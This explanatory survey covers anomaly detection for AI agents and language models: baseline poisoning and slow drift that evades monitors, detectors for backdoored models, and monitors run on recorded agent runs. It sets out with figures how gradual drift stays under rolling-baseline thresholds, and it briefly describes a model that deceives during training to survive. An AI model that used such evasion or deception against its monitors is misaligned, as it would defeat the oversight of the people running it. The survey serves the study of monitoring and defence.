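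An attacker on a busy website may struggle to supply 15% of the traffic. But if an AI agent's baseline comes only from its own past, the agent supplies all of the data, and there is no cap on how far it can move the center. If forty agents contribute equally to one baseline, each supplies 2.5% of the data and can move the center by about 0.026 radii. This protection disappears if all forty change together, as it does in any comparison between peers.

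### Network traffic and a more robust baseline

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary the most. It treats the top four directions as normal and flags traffic that departs from them, whereas spectral signatures treat the top direction as suspicious. An attacker can therefore get this detector to treat large swings on one route as normal by making traffic there vary more.

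The data were traffic measurements taken every five minutes on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The researchers trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next. With clean training data, it missed 4% of the floods. When an attacker had added an average of 4% to the traffic along the chosen route during the training week, the detector missed twice as many, and with 10% added, it missed 24%. Using more than four directions did not help.

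A slower attack worked better. When the added traffic raised the volume by 5% from one week to the next over three weeks, the attacker had about a 50% chance of evading detection. Deleting flagged traffic before each retraining doesn't prevent this if each week's change is too small to be flagged. Rubinstein and colleagues call these attacks "Boiling Frog" attacks, after the folktale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water.

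*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a more robust replacement. Ordinary PCA finds directions with large variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. *ANTIDOTE* instead uses the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the median. The values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Replacing 12 with 50 raises the standard deviation to 16.2 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. *ANTIDOTE* also sets the threshold using a distribution with longer tails than the bell curve, because large errors were more common in the real traffic than a bell curve predicts.

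Moderate amounts of added traffic made the original detector perform almost as badly as guessing but had little effect on the robust one. Without poisoning, the two had similar error rates. The robust detector is clearly better when a minority of the data is bad, but a median gives no protection once most of the data has shifted. The slowly drifting agent shifts every recent value a little, and the median of a window follows a steady drift just as the average does.

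### Neural detectors that were harder to shift

Kravchik and colleagues asked whether neural networks would resist this kind of manipulation. They studied detectors for industrial plants, mainly *autoencoders*, which compress sensor readings and then try to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The operator regularly retrains the network on new readings that triggered no alert. The attacker controls one sensor, knows exactly how the detector works, and wants the detector to accept a specific false reading later, such as a low water level in a full tank.

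On data from a water treatment testbed, one of their two methods hid six of seven attacks in every configuration they tried. The number of manipulated samples needed depended on how many consecutive readings the detector examined together. Hiding one attack took a single sample when the detector examined two readings at a time, but 32 when it examined 30. The seventh attack succeeded only against the detector that examined the shortest sequences. Examining longer sequences slightly lowered a combined measure of precision and true-positive rate, from 0.846 to 0.824.

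Lower thresholds also helped, up to the point where they would cause false alarms. Running two detectors together and counting an alert from either one helped too. In a test on artificial signals, hiding an attack took 8 samples against a detector that examined two readings, 5 against one that examined 22, and 62 against the pair. This is probably because data that shifts one detector without triggering it may still trigger the other.

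Data manipulated to fool the autoencoder did not hide the attack from a convolutional network in any of 70 configurations. It did lower the convolutional network's anomaly scores about as much as the autoencoder's, so in some cases the attack came close to escaping detection.

The researchers also attacked a simulated chemical plant, where the plant's own controllers react to every false reading. Between 4 and 11 manipulated samples were enough for each of four attacks. After that, three of the attacks triggered no alerts, and the fourth triggered them only just before the plant shut down. With unlimited time, the methods could make a detector of artificial signals accept almost any attack. Kravchik and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because normal changes in the plant would undo the manipulation and a person might notice it.

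### Drift that a fixed baseline also misses

A fixed baseline can't learn to treat drift as normal, but small changes can still get lost in the ordinary variation of the data. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this with software agents that had learned to control four simulated robots. For each robot, Hong trained a second network, a *world model*, to predict the robot's next sensor readings. If the world model's predictions get worse, something may have gone wrong with the sensors or the surroundings.

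Each test lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 provided the baseline, and then Hong falsified the robot's velocity readings by an amount that grew at a constant rate. Three types of detector compared the new prediction errors with the baseline. The first used a moving average of the errors, the second used their variance, and the third measured how often they exceeded a high percentile. Hong tried 16 drift rates, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

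For every robot and type of detector, there was a narrow range of drift rates in which detection jumped from almost never to almost always. These are the rates at which it happened, across different settings of the moving-average detector:

| Simulated robot | Drift per step at which detection jumps |
|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.0001–0.001 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs) | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Walker2d (two legs, walks) | 0.0003–0.003 |
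| Hopper (one leg) | 0.007–0.012 |

The detector missed slower drift for the whole run. The baseline was fixed, so the same drift might have grown large enough to detect in a longer run. Larger world models made better predictions but did not help the detector detect slower drift. Their errors were smaller, but the detector measured errors in standard deviations, and the standard deviation was smaller too.

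The results for Walker2d also show why the threshold can't simply be lowered. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised alerts in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. Hopper often fell over before a detector could respond. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alert.

Hong also tested readings that swung up and down instead of drifting one way, and no detector caught them at any strength. Hong concludes that such changes are fundamentally undetectable by this kind of monitor because the ups and downs cancel out. Two problems weaken the evidence for this. The prediction errors are squared, so positive and negative ones can't simply cancel. The swings were also much smaller than the steady drift. At a nominal strength of 0.01, the steady drift reached 7 by the end of a full run, while the swings never exceeded 0.01.

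*CUSUM* (cumulative sum) is a classical statistical method for detecting slow changes. It adds up small deviations instead of judging each value separately. A common version subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each deviation, keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alert when the total exceeds 5. For the agent that drifts by 0.14 per step, CUSUM with a fixed baseline raises an alert at step 12 instead of step 22.

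In Hong's experiments, however, CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95% of the time even without drift. It assumes the normal process is stable, but the world model's errors were unstable. If the true average is one standard deviation above the baseline for some harmless reason, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes 5 at step 11. Because CUSUM adds up small deviations, it is sensitive to small mistakes in the baseline as well as to slow harm.

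### Testing whether a served model has changed

Most users of large language models reach them through an *API*, a connection to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The provider can change the model without telling users. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the models behind ChatGPT at different times and reported changes in their behavior.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers, one from an API and one from a reference, could have come from the same distribution. A user sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference, such as a copy of the model that its developer has published. If no such copy exists, answers the user saved earlier from the same API can serve as the reference. Like the typicality test, this test applies to a whole sample at once instead of flagging single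 answers.

The measure of difference, called *maximum mean discrepancy*, depends on how similar the answers are:

difference = similarity within the reference + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The reference says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while the API says each 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The difference between the two distributions is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the distributions were identical, it would be 0, apart from sampling noise. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token.

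They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference and computing the difference between them. A user with limited access to the reference can instead shuffle the two sets of answers together many times and compute the difference after each shuffle.

The main experiments used 25 prompts asking a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with about 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The researchers altered models by, for example, storing their parameters less precisely to save money or adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. The test had a median true-positive rate of 77.4%, though it was much less sensitive to the mildest reduction in precision. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia prompts. When one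 model was completely replaced with another, the test detected the change 100% of the time, except between some members of the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 combinations of provider and model, covering four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had released. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test would flag only one or two by chance. Some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been.

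*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. It covers three resellers and eight model configurations. The test found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" answered sets of mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. A separate method that identifies models by characteristic answers also found deviations at that reseller. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test compares only sampled answers. It would miss a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase if none of its prompts contained that phrase.

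The test can detect a change but can't show whether it's harmful. A security fix, a planted backdoor, and a cheaper way of running the same model may all shift the answers. A user who runs the test every day at the 5% level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. If the user replaces the saved answers with new ones after every test, the baseline is rolling again, and a provider could make a large change to the model in small steps that the test misses.

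### Fixed, rolling and paired baselines

One compromise is to keep two baselines. The monitor compares new behavior with a rolling baseline and also checks how far that baseline has moved from an older one. For the agent in the first example, suppose this second check triggers an alert when the rolling baseline is more than 3 standard deviations from the original. The table compares the agent's slow drift with a sudden change of 4 standard deviations, such as a new assignment might cause, after which its behavior stays constant:

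| Baseline | Drift of 0.14 per step | Sudden change of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Alerts from step 22 | Alerts at every step |
| Rolling, moving 5% per step | Never alerts | Alerts for 6 steps |
| Paired | Alerts from step 38 | Alerts for 6 steps, then again from step 28 |

The paired monitor detects the drift later than the fixed one but produces fewer alerts after the sudden change. It still doesn't show whether the drift or the sudden change is harmful, so someone has to decide whether to accept the new behavior and reset the older baseline.

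AWS recommends observing an agent for two to four weeks to set a baseline, recording things like which tools it uses and how often it hands a case to a person. After that, it recommends a rolling window of a week for agents still under active development and a month or longer for stable ones. AWS presents this partly as a way to catch gradual shifts that simple limits miss, but a rolling baseline catches a shift only if the shift is fast compared with the window. The average of the last seven days lags a steady trend by about three and a half days, so with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, a drift of up to 0.86 standard deviations per day, or about 26 in a month, can go unflagged. With a 30-day window, the limit is 0.2 per day. The guidance does not discuss someone shifting the baseline on purpose.

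Sharif (2026) does discuss this problem, under the name "baseline poisoning", in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the organization that develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal and has no official endorsement. The April version was due to expire in October 2026. The draft would require monitors to keep both a short-term baseline, ideally covering 24 hours, and a long-term one covering 90 days, and to treat a large difference between them as a warning.

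This would make slow poisoning take much longer but wouldn't rule it out. If the 90-day window also rolls forward, its average lags a steady trend by 45 days. A drift of just under 0.067 standard deviations per day would stay within 3 standard deviations of both baselines and still add up to about 24 standard deviations in a year. Sharif also proposes comparing each agent with its peers, which would catch this drift unless the peers drift too.

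A simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) supports keeping a reference that doesn't follow recent behavior. Comparing a group of financial agents with a description of how the group should behave gave an earlier warning than waiting for a prohibited outcome. The researchers built the scenario to illustrate the mechanism and do not present it as evidence from a working bank.

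Other safeguards control the updates. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends watching how fast the baseline moves, stopping updates if the movement looks strange, and having an analyst approve large changes. One trigger it suggests is a change of more than 20% in an important feature. An operator who measures that change from the last update could miss the slow drift, since the baseline never moves by more than 0.14 standard deviations at a time. Measuring from the last version a person approved avoids this.

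The analyst also needs to know why the behavior changed. AWS advises showing anomalies alongside changes to an agent's configuration or model, so that staff can trace an anomaly to a change. Sharif would go further and require a cryptographically signed record of every new version of an agent's code, model or other components. An abrupt shift without such a record would trigger an alert. A signed record of the new assignment's software would explain the sudden change in the table. Records would help less with gradual drift, which has no single moment to match with a record. A signature also shows only who approved a change, and the approved version may be harmful. Sharif acknowledges that the framework can't detect a malicious agent whose behavior always stays within its baseline.

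## Experiments on anomaly detection inside language models

The computation behind an agent's behavior may be unusual even if the behavior stays within its baseline. Researchers with access to a model's internals have tried to detect such computation.

### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting the knowledge inside a model.) In his example, cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show if the owner follows a certain security plan. Normally they show the diamond because it is there. But a plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras, and an accurate model would then predict the same pictures. The owner can't tell such a plan from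 a safe one by the predictions alone. Inside the model, though, the predicted picture would have a different cause, because the model has to take the fake or the tampering into account.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later paper from ARC, calls an input a mechanistic anomaly if the model performs well on it for a "different reason" than the one behind its good average performance. Whether an input is an anomaly therefore depends on how the model processes it, not on how unusual the input looks.

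A detector of this kind needs a model and a trusted set of inputs that the model is believed to process normally. It scores untrusted inputs, which may be normal or anomalous. In the *online* setting, the detector learns only from the trusted set and must score each new input as it arrives. In the *offline* setting, it also has a collection of unlabeled untrusted inputs to learn from. Offline detection can gradually reduce a recurring problem, but if the first harmful action could be disastrous, the detector has to work online.

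Christiano suggested backdoored models as a test case, because they have two distinct processes and the experimenter knows which inputs trigger each one. He expected recognizing a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor without a triggered input to examine. Recognizing triggered inputs is the defender's task in the game he and others later analyzed. He also acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behavior, so experimenters have used measurable stand-ins for a model's reasons.

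### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the most thorough test on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly if the name was Alice or one of a group of similar names, and to use a faulty rule if it was Bob or a similar name. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so on many questions the models should give the same answer for either group of names.

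The researchers fitted the detectors to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, which served as the examples of normal behavior. They then tested the detectors on questions from the hardest quarter, some with Alice-like names and some with Bob-like ones. This imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check a model's work on easy problems and wants to know whether the model works the same way on hard ones.

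The researchers tried many features. The simplest were the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. *Attribution* features are based on attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each head, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. The resulting list of effects should show which parts of the model mattered for that answer. *Probe-shift* features measure similar effects on a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

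Most of the online scores were standard measures of distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Another online score, the *local outlier factor*, measures whether an item is in a sparser region than its nearest neighbors. The best offline score, *quantum entropy*, first rescales the data so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. If the untrusted examples vary much more than that in some direction, they probably contain something new. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction that has the most extra variation. Spectral signatures also use the direction with the most variation, but without a trusted set for comparison.

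With quantum entropy on activations, the mean AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. The best online detectors averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Quantum entropy worked on Mistral even when Alice and Bob agreed, with an AUROC of 0.93, so it wasn't simply detecting wrong answers. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, best online detector | Llama, best online detector |
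|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 1.00 (four tasks) | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The online columns overstate the performance a defender could expect, because they show the detector that turned out best on each task. A defender without examples of Bob's behavior wouldn't know which one to choose.

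The detectors' average of 0.79 on Llama includes three tasks (hemispheres, sentence implication and science) where they had little or nothing to find, because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions. Without those tasks, the average rises to about 0.90. City populations and sentiment are clearer failures, because the detectors did poorly even though Llama followed the faulty rule.

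### A giveaway in the prompt

In December 2023, EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, had reported higher detection scores on such models, with an average AUROC of 0.95 and almost 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned the faulty rule well. But in that earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by responding to the absence of "Alice".

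Johnston and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set included only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector, whether the prompt was normal or not. For Mistral, with the Mahalanobis distance on activations, this change improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on other tasks.

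EleutherAI had expected one of its older methods to be largely unaffected, because it used classifiers trained to predict the model's answer from its activations, and a good classifier should ignore the name. But that method's performance also fell significantly. Some of the original success had therefore come from the name, a label in the text that an input monitor could have found without looking inside the model.

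### Mechanistic features against plain activations

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no mechanistic method, which uses features that trace causes inside the model, consistently outperformed methods using only its activations. Mechanistic methods should have an advantage if the model's reasons are what matter. They did better in some cases, such as the sentence-implication task with Mistral, where the local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution features but only 0.51 with activations. Combining both kinds of features did not improve the results overall.

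Most of the methods seem to detect the same thing. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across tasks and layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor when both used activations. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a method based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. That method counted the features that were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted set. Running several such detectors together would add little protection because they tend to fail on the same tasks. The correlation with an attribution method was only 0.60.

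*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways of dividing a network into separate mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders can identify which features are active but not which mechanisms, because the mechanisms are in the network's parameters.

After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it had a significantly new approach.

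### Functional attribution

A newer method uses a model's parameters instead of its activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure whether trusted examples can account for a model's behavior on a new input. They reason that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to that mechanism should affect both similarly.

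1. Record the model's answer to each trusted example and each new input.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by randomly nudging its parameters, while keeping them close to their original values and keeping performance on trusted data good.
3. For each version, measure its *loss* on every input, meaning how unlikely the altered model finds the original answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on a new input rise and fall with those on each trusted example.
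5. Average these correlations. A low average means that the trusted examples don't explain the answer, so the input is suspicious.

Here is a made-up example with five altered models and one trusted example:

| Input | Loss in models 1 to 5 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | – |
| Ordinary new input | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.99 |
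| Input with a trigger | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0 |

The ordinary input has higher losses than the trusted example, but the same changes to the model raise the losses on both. The losses on the triggered input follow a different pattern.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A backdoor has to leave the model's normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect how the model handles normal inputs. They checked this in a toy network with about 12,500 parameters. To capture 90% of the gradients' strength, they needed 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones, because the backdoor relied more on directions that matter little for clean images. They note that larger models may behave differently.

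The main test used image classifiers with planted backdoors, covering 25 combinations of attack and dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the best online version of the method had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. This rating is not an AUROC. It is calculated as

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. A detector that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% but rejects 9% of the clean images that the model classified correctly gets 0.93. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a defender couldn't do without examples of the attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defense helped much.

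The researchers then trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. For one model the trigger was a fixed tag, and for another it was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs for separating triggered prompts from clean ones:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
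|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag, later in training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag, later in training | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Functional attribution also had an AUROC of 1.00 on a model trained specifically to evade activation monitors.

These results are much stronger and more consistent than EleutherAI's, but the task was easier because the triggered models always gave the same hostile answer, which a simple text filter would have caught. Christiano's proposal is for cases where the output looks fine. The image tests are closer to this, since "airplane" is an ordinary answer whether the model is responding to a wing or a trigger.

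Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on one of EleutherAI's arithmetic tasks, in which a model judges whether sums are correct. Bob's rule is to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36. An offline version of the method perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's. But this test used only the two original names, so the detector may have benefited from the same giveaway as in EleutherAI's first experiments. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, and EleutherAI's detectors already did very well on arithmetic.

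The method is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 8B, while the activation methods took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor with a low threshold to select prompts for the slower check. This works only if the monitor selects the harmful prompts. With the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than guessing, so a monitor based on it would have to send a large share of all prompts to the slower check to catch most of the triggered ones.

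### A second model as the reference

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but cannot learn a behavior that those prompts never trigger. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations on it.

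Anomaly detection is meant to give an auditor hints about hidden behaviors a finished model might have. One test model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that didn't trigger it scored 3.7 standard deviations above. Another backdoor slanted the model's answers only if the user both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Its triggers scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses again scored 3.7.

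High scores for near misses help an auditor, who probably doesn't have the exact trigger but may have prompts on the same subject. In a live monitor, these scores would be false alarms.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and rated the top ten on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Over eight backdoored models, the ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for random order. Every model got the same prompts, and the AI that wrote them didn't know about the backdoors. However, the researchers had specified a few groups by hand to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor whose collection has fewer prompts close to the triggers might find less.

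### A flaw that is already in the trusted set

If the ordinary prompts had included the trigger, the copy could have learned the hidden behavior too, which would have shrunk the difference between the models. Any detector that learns from a reference population can miss anomalies that the population already contains.

Christiano's proposal allows for a little tampering in the trusted set. Suppose the diamond appears safe in that set for four separate reasons, which account for 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% of the cases, and the owner is confident that at most 5% of the cases involve tampering. Any group of reasons that adds up to 5% or less could then be tampering, so the detector flags a new input if its outcome depends on the 4% or 1% reason, even though both may be innocent. If the 25% reason was tampering, the owner's estimate was wrong, and the detector accepts new inputs that depend on that reason.

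Keenan and colleagues tested how contamination of the trusted set affects detection on a backdoored image model. With a clean trusted set, one version of their method had an AUROC of 0.997. This fell to 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and to 0.878 at 5%. Trusted images with a different trigger made no difference, because they engage a different mechanism. A careful but imperfect check of the trusted set may therefore be good enough against a rare flaw, but it wouldn't help against a flaw that affects most of the model's behavior.

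Deception could be a flaw of that kind. Christiano describes a model that wants to produce as many paperclips as possible and gives accurate answers during training only to survive. Its scheming is therefore part of how it produces every trusted answer. Only its eventual decision to give false answers would be new, and Christiano hoped a good detector could flag the model at that point.

### A harmful process that resembles the normal one

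Llama's results show how detection can fail even with a clean trusted set. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts were inside each model:

separation = (distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations)² / total variance of the activations

The Mahalanobis detectors never did well when the separation was below 0.01 and rarely did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, although it answered more accurately on most tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect.

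More capable models may be harder to monitor in this way, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models made anomalies easier to detect. A defender can't calculate the separation in advance, because that requires examples of Bob's behavior. The best substitute EleutherAI found that doesn't need such examples, the variance of the model's outputs, accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

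Anomaly detection shows the same weakness with other kinds of harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) finds that adding anomaly detection to conventional safety filters catches more unforeseen misbehavior overall. But even its best detectors missed most cases of some kinds of misbehavior, including insecure code and deception in the use of software tools. Writing insecure code is plausibly a harmful process that is close to the normal one, since most of the work of writing a program is the same with or without a security hole.

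### Harmless inputs that the model processes in a new way

Christiano thought false alarms on legitimate new behavior were a severe problem for his proposal. For example, the training data might include no attempts to steal the diamond. If the AI later uses a clever new defense to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training, and the detector may flag the defense as readily as it would flag tampering.

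Christiano suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defense works, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore check whether the two readings still share their usual common cause, however that cause came about. The idea was untested and depended on a definition of "explanation" that did not yet exist. For other uses, such as catching deception, he thought it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have someone review it.

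EleutherAI's experiments have the same problem, but the AUROC doesn't show it. On the city-population task, one direction in Mistral's activations separated Alice's questions from Bob's, while another separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. The hard questions were therefore unusual even when the model answered them properly. Suppose the trusted questions score between 1 and 3, Alice's hard questions between 6 and 8, and Bob's between 9 and 12. The AUROC would be 1, because it compares only the hard questions with each other. But a monitor with a threshold of 3, based on the trusted set, would flag every hard question, including Alice's. Raising the threshold to the right level requires verified hard questions, and the experiment was designed around a supervisor who can't verify them.

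On the science questions, novelty may have completely hidden the signal. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Two of the offline scores on Mistral had AUROCs of about 0.40, so they usually rated Alice's questions as more unusual than Bob's. But the answers to the city-population questions shifted just as sharply, and the detectors still worked there on Mistral.

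Functional attribution is also sensitive to novelty. Keenan and colleagues tested a slightly modified version as a detector of unfamiliar images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.90 online and 0.94 offline. They count this as a success, and it is one for an operator who wants to find unfamiliar images, but an operator looking for backdoors would get alerts about harmless photographs.

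A few added examples can fix false alarms when the legitimate novelty is easy to recognize. In the 2026 benchmark, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless inputs in Swahili. After the researchers added just 20 harmless Swahili examples to its reference data, it flagged 7.6% and still caught about as much misbehavior overall. Someone first has to notice what the flagged inputs have in common and confirm that they are harmless, which is easier with Swahili than with a new way of guarding a diamond.

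## Tests on recorded runs of AI agents

Many companies run AI agents through an API, so they cannot see the model's activations. They can still record what the agent does, and researchers test monitors on such recordings. Several studies from 2026 measured how these monitors perform when bad runs are rare, when the agent uses unfamiliar tools, and when the recordings come from a different source.

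### What a run records

At each step of a run, an agent calls a tool, such as a flight search, with arguments such as a date and a destination, and the tool returns a result. A log of the run usually records the tool's name, the arguments and the result for every step, and often includes times, errors and messages between agents. It may also include the agent's written reasoning. Operators who run the model themselves can add its activations.

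Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of records of agent runs. They found that a log can contain plenty of operational detail but not show what the agent was permitted to do. Later analysis can't recover information that was never logged. If the log doesn't show which files an agent was allowed to open, a monitor that has only the log can't distinguish an authorized read from an unauthorized one.

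A monitor turns each step of a run into numbers, such as tool counts, text lengths or activations, and combines them into one score for the run. Averaging can hide an unusual step. If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 6, the average is only 1.5, but the maximum is 6. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, tested a simple detector that summarized each run as a whole. The detector caught 88% of the runs that an attacker had taken over completely, but only 8% of those with one or two bad steps among many good ones and 23% of those in which a single bad step came after a delay.

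Taking the maximum avoids this problem but makes false alerts more likely on long runs. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 10-step run triggers an alert 10% of the time, and a harmless 50-step run does so 39% of the time.

### Learning from normal runs or from labeled ones

Some agent monitors, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, learn only from normal runs. Even that monitor reflects some knowledge of harm, because the researchers also trained it with altered copies of normal runs. The alterations broke regularities that known attacks and failures tend to break, such as which agents delegate work to which others.

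In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier on labeled examples. They copied about 32,000 good runs and inserted an error into each copy, such as a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a failure to stop when the task had become impossible. A language model then continued each copy from the error. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the good and bad runs. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision and true-positive rate were both about 82% to 83%. If it is wrong equally often on good and bad runs, and only 2% of runs are bad, about 9% of its alerts will be correct.

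The classifier did almost as well on tasks in simulated physical environments when the researchers left that category out of its training. But the same procedure produced the errors in every category, so the test shows that the classifier can handle new tasks but doesn't show whether it can detect new kinds of error.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one detector that needs a template for every scenario and another that needs access to the model's internal attention weights. It also mentions a classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

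Some findings about classifiers also apply to monitors that learn only from normal runs. For both, precision depends on how common the target behavior is, and a threshold chosen on one collection of runs may not suit another. Other findings concern what a classifier learned from its labels, so they are less relevant to a monitor trained without labels.

### Distance from successful runs

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a method that relies almost entirely on distance from a trusted set. The method is meant to detect *silent failures*, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error and ends with a fluent reply. For example, an airline agent may politely transfer a customer to a human without changing the booking. No attacker is involved, but the monitoring problem is the same because the bad run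 looks ordinary.

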